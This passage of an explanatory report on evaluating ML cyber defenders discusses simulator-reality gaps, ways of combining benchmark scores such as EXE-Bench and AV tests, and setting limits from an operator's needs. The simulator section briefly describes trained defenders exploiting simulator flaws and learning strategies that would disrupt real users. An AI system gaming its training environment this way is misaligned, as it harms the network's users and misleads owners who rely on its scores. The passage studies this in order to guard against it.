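More episodes and seeds make a simulator score more precise, but they don't show whether the simulator resembles a real network. Hicks and colleagues, summarising a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, divide the difference between simulators and real networks into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between simulated machines, users and attackers and real ones. The *modelling gap* arises when designers turn network defence into a learning problem, with fixed observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

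A defender can exploit differences between a simulator and a real network without anyone intending it. Some simulators give the defender information about which machines are compromised that no monitoring tool can reliably provide. Some have the attacker and defender take turns, although both can act at any time on a real network. If the simulated users are unrealistic, the defender may learn a strategy that would disrupt real users.

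Time is especially hard to represent. A simulated episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the network resets, while a real intruder may wait months before acting. In CAGE Challenge 4, the attacker is also present in every episode. An owner therefore can't use KEEP's 77 restores per episode to estimate how many restores to expect in an ordinary month, when there may be no attack.

Measured exploitability is a lower bound on the defender's true exploitability in the simulated network, but these gaps mean it isn't one for the real network, because a trained attacker may succeed through a flaw that exists only in the simulator. Real attackers also have options that the simulator leaves out. Jankowski states that nobody has validated NetForge RL against real network data or live attack exercises, and that its results don't carry over to working systems without further study.

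Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simulator against an emulated network that runs real software. They cite a British defence project that moved a responder from a simulator to a real system with some success, but only after considerable engineering work. A network's owner could also let a responder recommend actions on the production network without carrying them out. This would show how often its recommendations would disrupt ordinary work, but not whether they would stop an attacker.

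## How can several measures be combined to choose a defender?

An owner who tests several defenders will rarely find one that is best on every measure. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), the most accurate intrusion detector fell from 99.98% accuracy to about 27% after slight changes to the traffic data, while a neural network kept 95.48%. In Herzog and colleagues' test, the detector with the highest F1 was not the best at ranking its own errors. Silva's responders earned less reward in order to stay within their budgets. The owner has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another, and every formula that combines measures includes such a decision.

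### Thirty detectors and four scores

EXE-Bench, a benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, ranks 30 detectors of Windows malware. All of them trained on the same 600,000 or so files from EMBER, dated 2017 or earlier. Each detector receives four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Performance at deployment (P)** is F1 on other files from the same period. Where the design allowed it, the team set the alarm threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.
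- **Performance over time (T)** is the average F1 over ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022, weighted by the number of files: T = Σ (nᵢ / n) × F1ᵢ.
- **Robustness (R)** is the area under a curve of detection rate against the number of bytes an attacker changed or added, divided by the largest possible area.
- **Inference (I)** is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time in seconds to check a file without a graphics processor.

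The overall score is the plain average, S = (P + T + R + I) / 4. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of the same four scores, for comparison.

| Detector | P | T | R | I | S | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EmberGBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BBDnn, vote over fixed chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
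| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| BBDnn, vote over random deletions | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

EmberGBDT, which combines many decision trees and uses features designed by experts, ranks first on P, T and R but only 14th on speed. MalConv and NGramConv are neural networks that read a file's bytes directly. MalConv ranks second at deployment but no better than 21st over time. NGramConv ranks third at deployment and second over time, but 25th on robustness.

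Ponte and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.48. They consider this consistent enough to justify the average. The agreement is statistically significant, but it corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.31 between pairs of scores, so the scores disagree a good deal in ways the average doesn't show.

Speed has the most influence on the final order. Without it, the version of BBDnn that votes over random deletions rises from 22nd place to fourth. That detector takes about three seconds per file, and its score is low partly because t is measured in seconds. If t were in minutes, its I would be 0.95 and it would come fourth even with speed included.

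The other scores also depend on details of the test. The last four-month period supplies 43% of the files behind T, so T mostly reflects early 2022 and is a weaker measure of steady performance. BBDnn reads only about 100 KB of each file, so it may never read material that an attacker adds elsewhere. The team tested the voting detectors only on files prepared against other detectors, because attacking the voting detectors directly took too much computing time. This may overstate their robustness.

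### Adding and multiplying

S is a *weighted sum* with equal weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for rankings of countries, stresses that all weights, including equal ones, are value judgements. In a sum, the weights determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. BBDnn checks a file about an eighth of a second faster than EmberGBDT, which gives it a lead of 0.11 on I. That cancels its deficit of 0.11 on T, although few owners would accept so much lost detection for an eighth of a second. If the weight on speed rose from 25% to slightly over 30%, with the other measures sharing the rest equally, BBDnn would rank first.

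A sum can also count the same weakness several times. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, proposed a Robustness Index for intrusion detectors:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3.

Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the classes. A detector with 0.90 on both accuracy measures and a 30% attack success rate gets the same index, 0.83, as one with 0.80 on both and a 10% attack success rate. The test set for the two accuracy measures also includes the disguised attacks, so each successful evasion lowers all three terms of the index. Alatawi recommends publishing the index with its parts.

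A *product*, usually in the form of a geometric mean, punishes very low scores more. For n scores with equal weights, it is

(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n).

NGramConv drops from 0.66 to 0.44 and ResNet18 from 0.61 to 0.26, which seems fair for detectors that fail against almost any manipulation. Still, a high score can offset a low one in a product too, since doubling one score cancels the effect of halving another.

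### Requirements and frontiers

With *minimum requirements*, a strong result on one measure can't make up for missing the limit on another. The owner rejects every defender that misses a limit and ranks the rest. Commercial testers already work this way. To earn approval in July 2026, products in AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) had to reach 90% in two protection tests. They also had to raise no false alarms on common business software, raise fewer than 50 on any clean software or websites, and keep their effect on computer speed below a set score. According to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), 15 of the 16 products qualified, so a buyer still had to rank them. Limits can also separate nearly equal products, since one at 89.9% fails and one at 90.1% passes.

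A *Pareto frontier* requires no weights or limits. It excludes a defender only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On EXE-Bench's rounded scores, this leaves five of the 30 detectors, which are the first five in the table. EmberGBDT alone eliminates every detector that is no faster than it is. The frontier is a good first filter, but it doesn't show which of the five to choose, and it includes NGramConv, whose robustness is only 0.06.

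The same idea can guide training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll (2024) trained responders with two separate objectives, defending the network and keeping its users' critical functions running, instead of merging them into one reward.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of combining different units by averaging each candidate's ranks, which EXE-Bench also does as a supplement. These averages can be unstable. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on accuracy, speed and answer length in 57 subjects. In 44 of them, they found a case where adding another model reversed the order of two models whose own results had not changed. Letting each measure vote on every pair of models is no safer, since in 51 subjects they found three models where the first beat the second, the second beat the third,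 and the third beat the first. Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, proves that no method of merging rankings can avoid all such faults for every possible set of rankings. A fixed limit such as "at least 90%" avoids them because it is applied to each candidate separately.

### A worked selection

Suppose an owner is choosing between three defenders that detect attacks and isolate machines. The owner's one hard limit is that downtime must stay within its budget in at least 95% of episodes.

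| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection over time (AUT) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Detection of disguised attacks | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Episodes within the downtime budget | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.830 |
| Geometric mean | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.790 | 0.886 | 0.894 |

With equal weights, A has the highest sum, even though it breaks the budget in 30% of episodes. A scores 0.10 and 0.20 higher than B on the two detection measures, which outweighs scoring 0.26 lower on the budget measure. The geometric mean also ranks A first. All three defenders are on the Pareto frontier, so comparing them that way doesn't rule any of them out.

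Raising the weight on the budget to 0.6 reverses the order. An owner could reject A this way, but the weight needed depends on the candidates. A defender with better detection than A and the same violations might still rank first. With the minimum requirement, the owner rejects A whatever its other scores are. The owner then chooses between B and C by deciding which kind of detection matters more. B is better if ordinary drift is the main worry, and C if attackers are likely to disguise their files.

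### When a measure becomes a target

Once sales depend on a score, developers have a reason to raise it, even in ways that don't improve protection. To raise R in EXE-Bench, a developer could build a detector that reads less of each file. The benchmark's attacks would then reach the detector less often, but it might also miss some real malware.

AV-Comparatives lets vendors choose their products' settings, but it uses the same settings in every business test throughout the year. Otherwise, a vendor could choose maximum protection for the protection test and maximum speed for the speed test. The limits on false alarms have a similar purpose, because a product can block more attacks by blocking more of everything. An owner can likewise pair each measure with one that would get worse if the defender took the obvious shortcut, such as recall with false alarms, or the violation rate with the damage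 the attacker does.

A target also stops distinguishing candidates once they all meet it. AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2026) awards up to six points each for protection, speed and usability. In July and August 2026, all 16 products earned the "Top product" label, which requires 17.5 of the 18 points, and 11 had full marks. The products may all be very good, or their makers may have learned how to score well on the test. Either way, the total no longer helps a buyer choose. The lower seal of approval requires only ten points. On the total alone, a product could qualify with one point for protection and nine for speed and usability combined.

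### Carrying uncertainty into the ranking

A ranking puts defenders in order even when the differences between them are due to chance. In the AV-Comparatives test of 200 web-based attacks, two products let none through and 13 others let through between one and four. Even a difference of four to zero on the same 200 cases has a p-value of 0.125, so only the last product, which let nine through, can be distinguished from the leaders. Pareto frontiers are just as sensitive to small differences. In that test, Bitdefender, Microsoft and VIPRE form the frontier for protection and false alarms, and a single missed attack keeps Avast, ESET and Norton off it.

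Checks against minimum requirements should also account for sampling error. Suppose the budget figures for B and C come from 100 independent episodes each. B broke its budget in four episodes, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its true violation rate is about 8.9%. C broke its budget in one, which gives an upper bound of about 4.7%. At this confidence level, only C's results are enough to conclude that it meets the 5% limit. If B's true rate is 4%, it would take roughly 1,000 episodes to establish that B meets the limit too.

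The owner can check a ranking based on a combined score by recalculating it many times, each time with a new sample of the test episodes, months and training seeds, and counting how often each defender comes first. The OECD handbook recommends also varying the weights and the method of combination. In its example, a ranking of 23 countries by technology, Finland came first or tied for first under all five weighting methods, while Norway's place ranged from fifth to 16th. A defender that stays first under every weighting, as Finland did, is a safe choice, but one whose place varies as much as Norway's is a good choice only for owners with particular priorities. EXE-Bench's website lets users change the weights, but Ponte and colleagues give no margin of error for EmberGBDT's lead of 0.01.

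### Requirements from the operator's situation

The limits should come from the owner's circumstances, and the owner should write them down before seeing any results.

**Analyst capacity** limits the acceptable number of alarms. If a detector checks 100,000 harmless files a day and analysts can review 50 false alarms, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.05%. At EXE-Bench's usual threshold of 1%, the team would get 1,000 false alarms a day. This owner needs to know each detector's recall at 0.05%, which P doesn't show. If the detector also refers uncertain cases, analysts need time to review those in the same working day.

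**The retraining interval** determines which part of the decline matters. Suppose the owner needs an F1 of at least 0.80, and a detector starts at 0.90 and loses 1.5 points a month. It will be at 0.81 after six months and below the limit after seven, so an owner who retrains once a year should reject it. An owner who retrains every month can accept it, but needs limits on negative flips and on the number of new labels. EXE-Bench is less useful for monthly retraining, since its time test starts a year after the newest training data. Its S also leaves out training time. Including it would favour EmberGBDT even more, because EmberGBDT retrains in four minutes once the features are ready, while MalConv takes almost 20 hours.

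The cost of downtime determines how many restores a responder is allowed. If each restore costs the business $200 in lost work and the owner accepts losing $10,000 a month, the budget is 50 restores a month. Machines that must never go offline, such as those that run a hospital's intensive care unit, need a separate limit of zero restores.

Strict limits may rule out every candidate. The owner can then relax one limit, knowing the consequences, or let the best candidate recommend actions while a person decides whether to carry them out.
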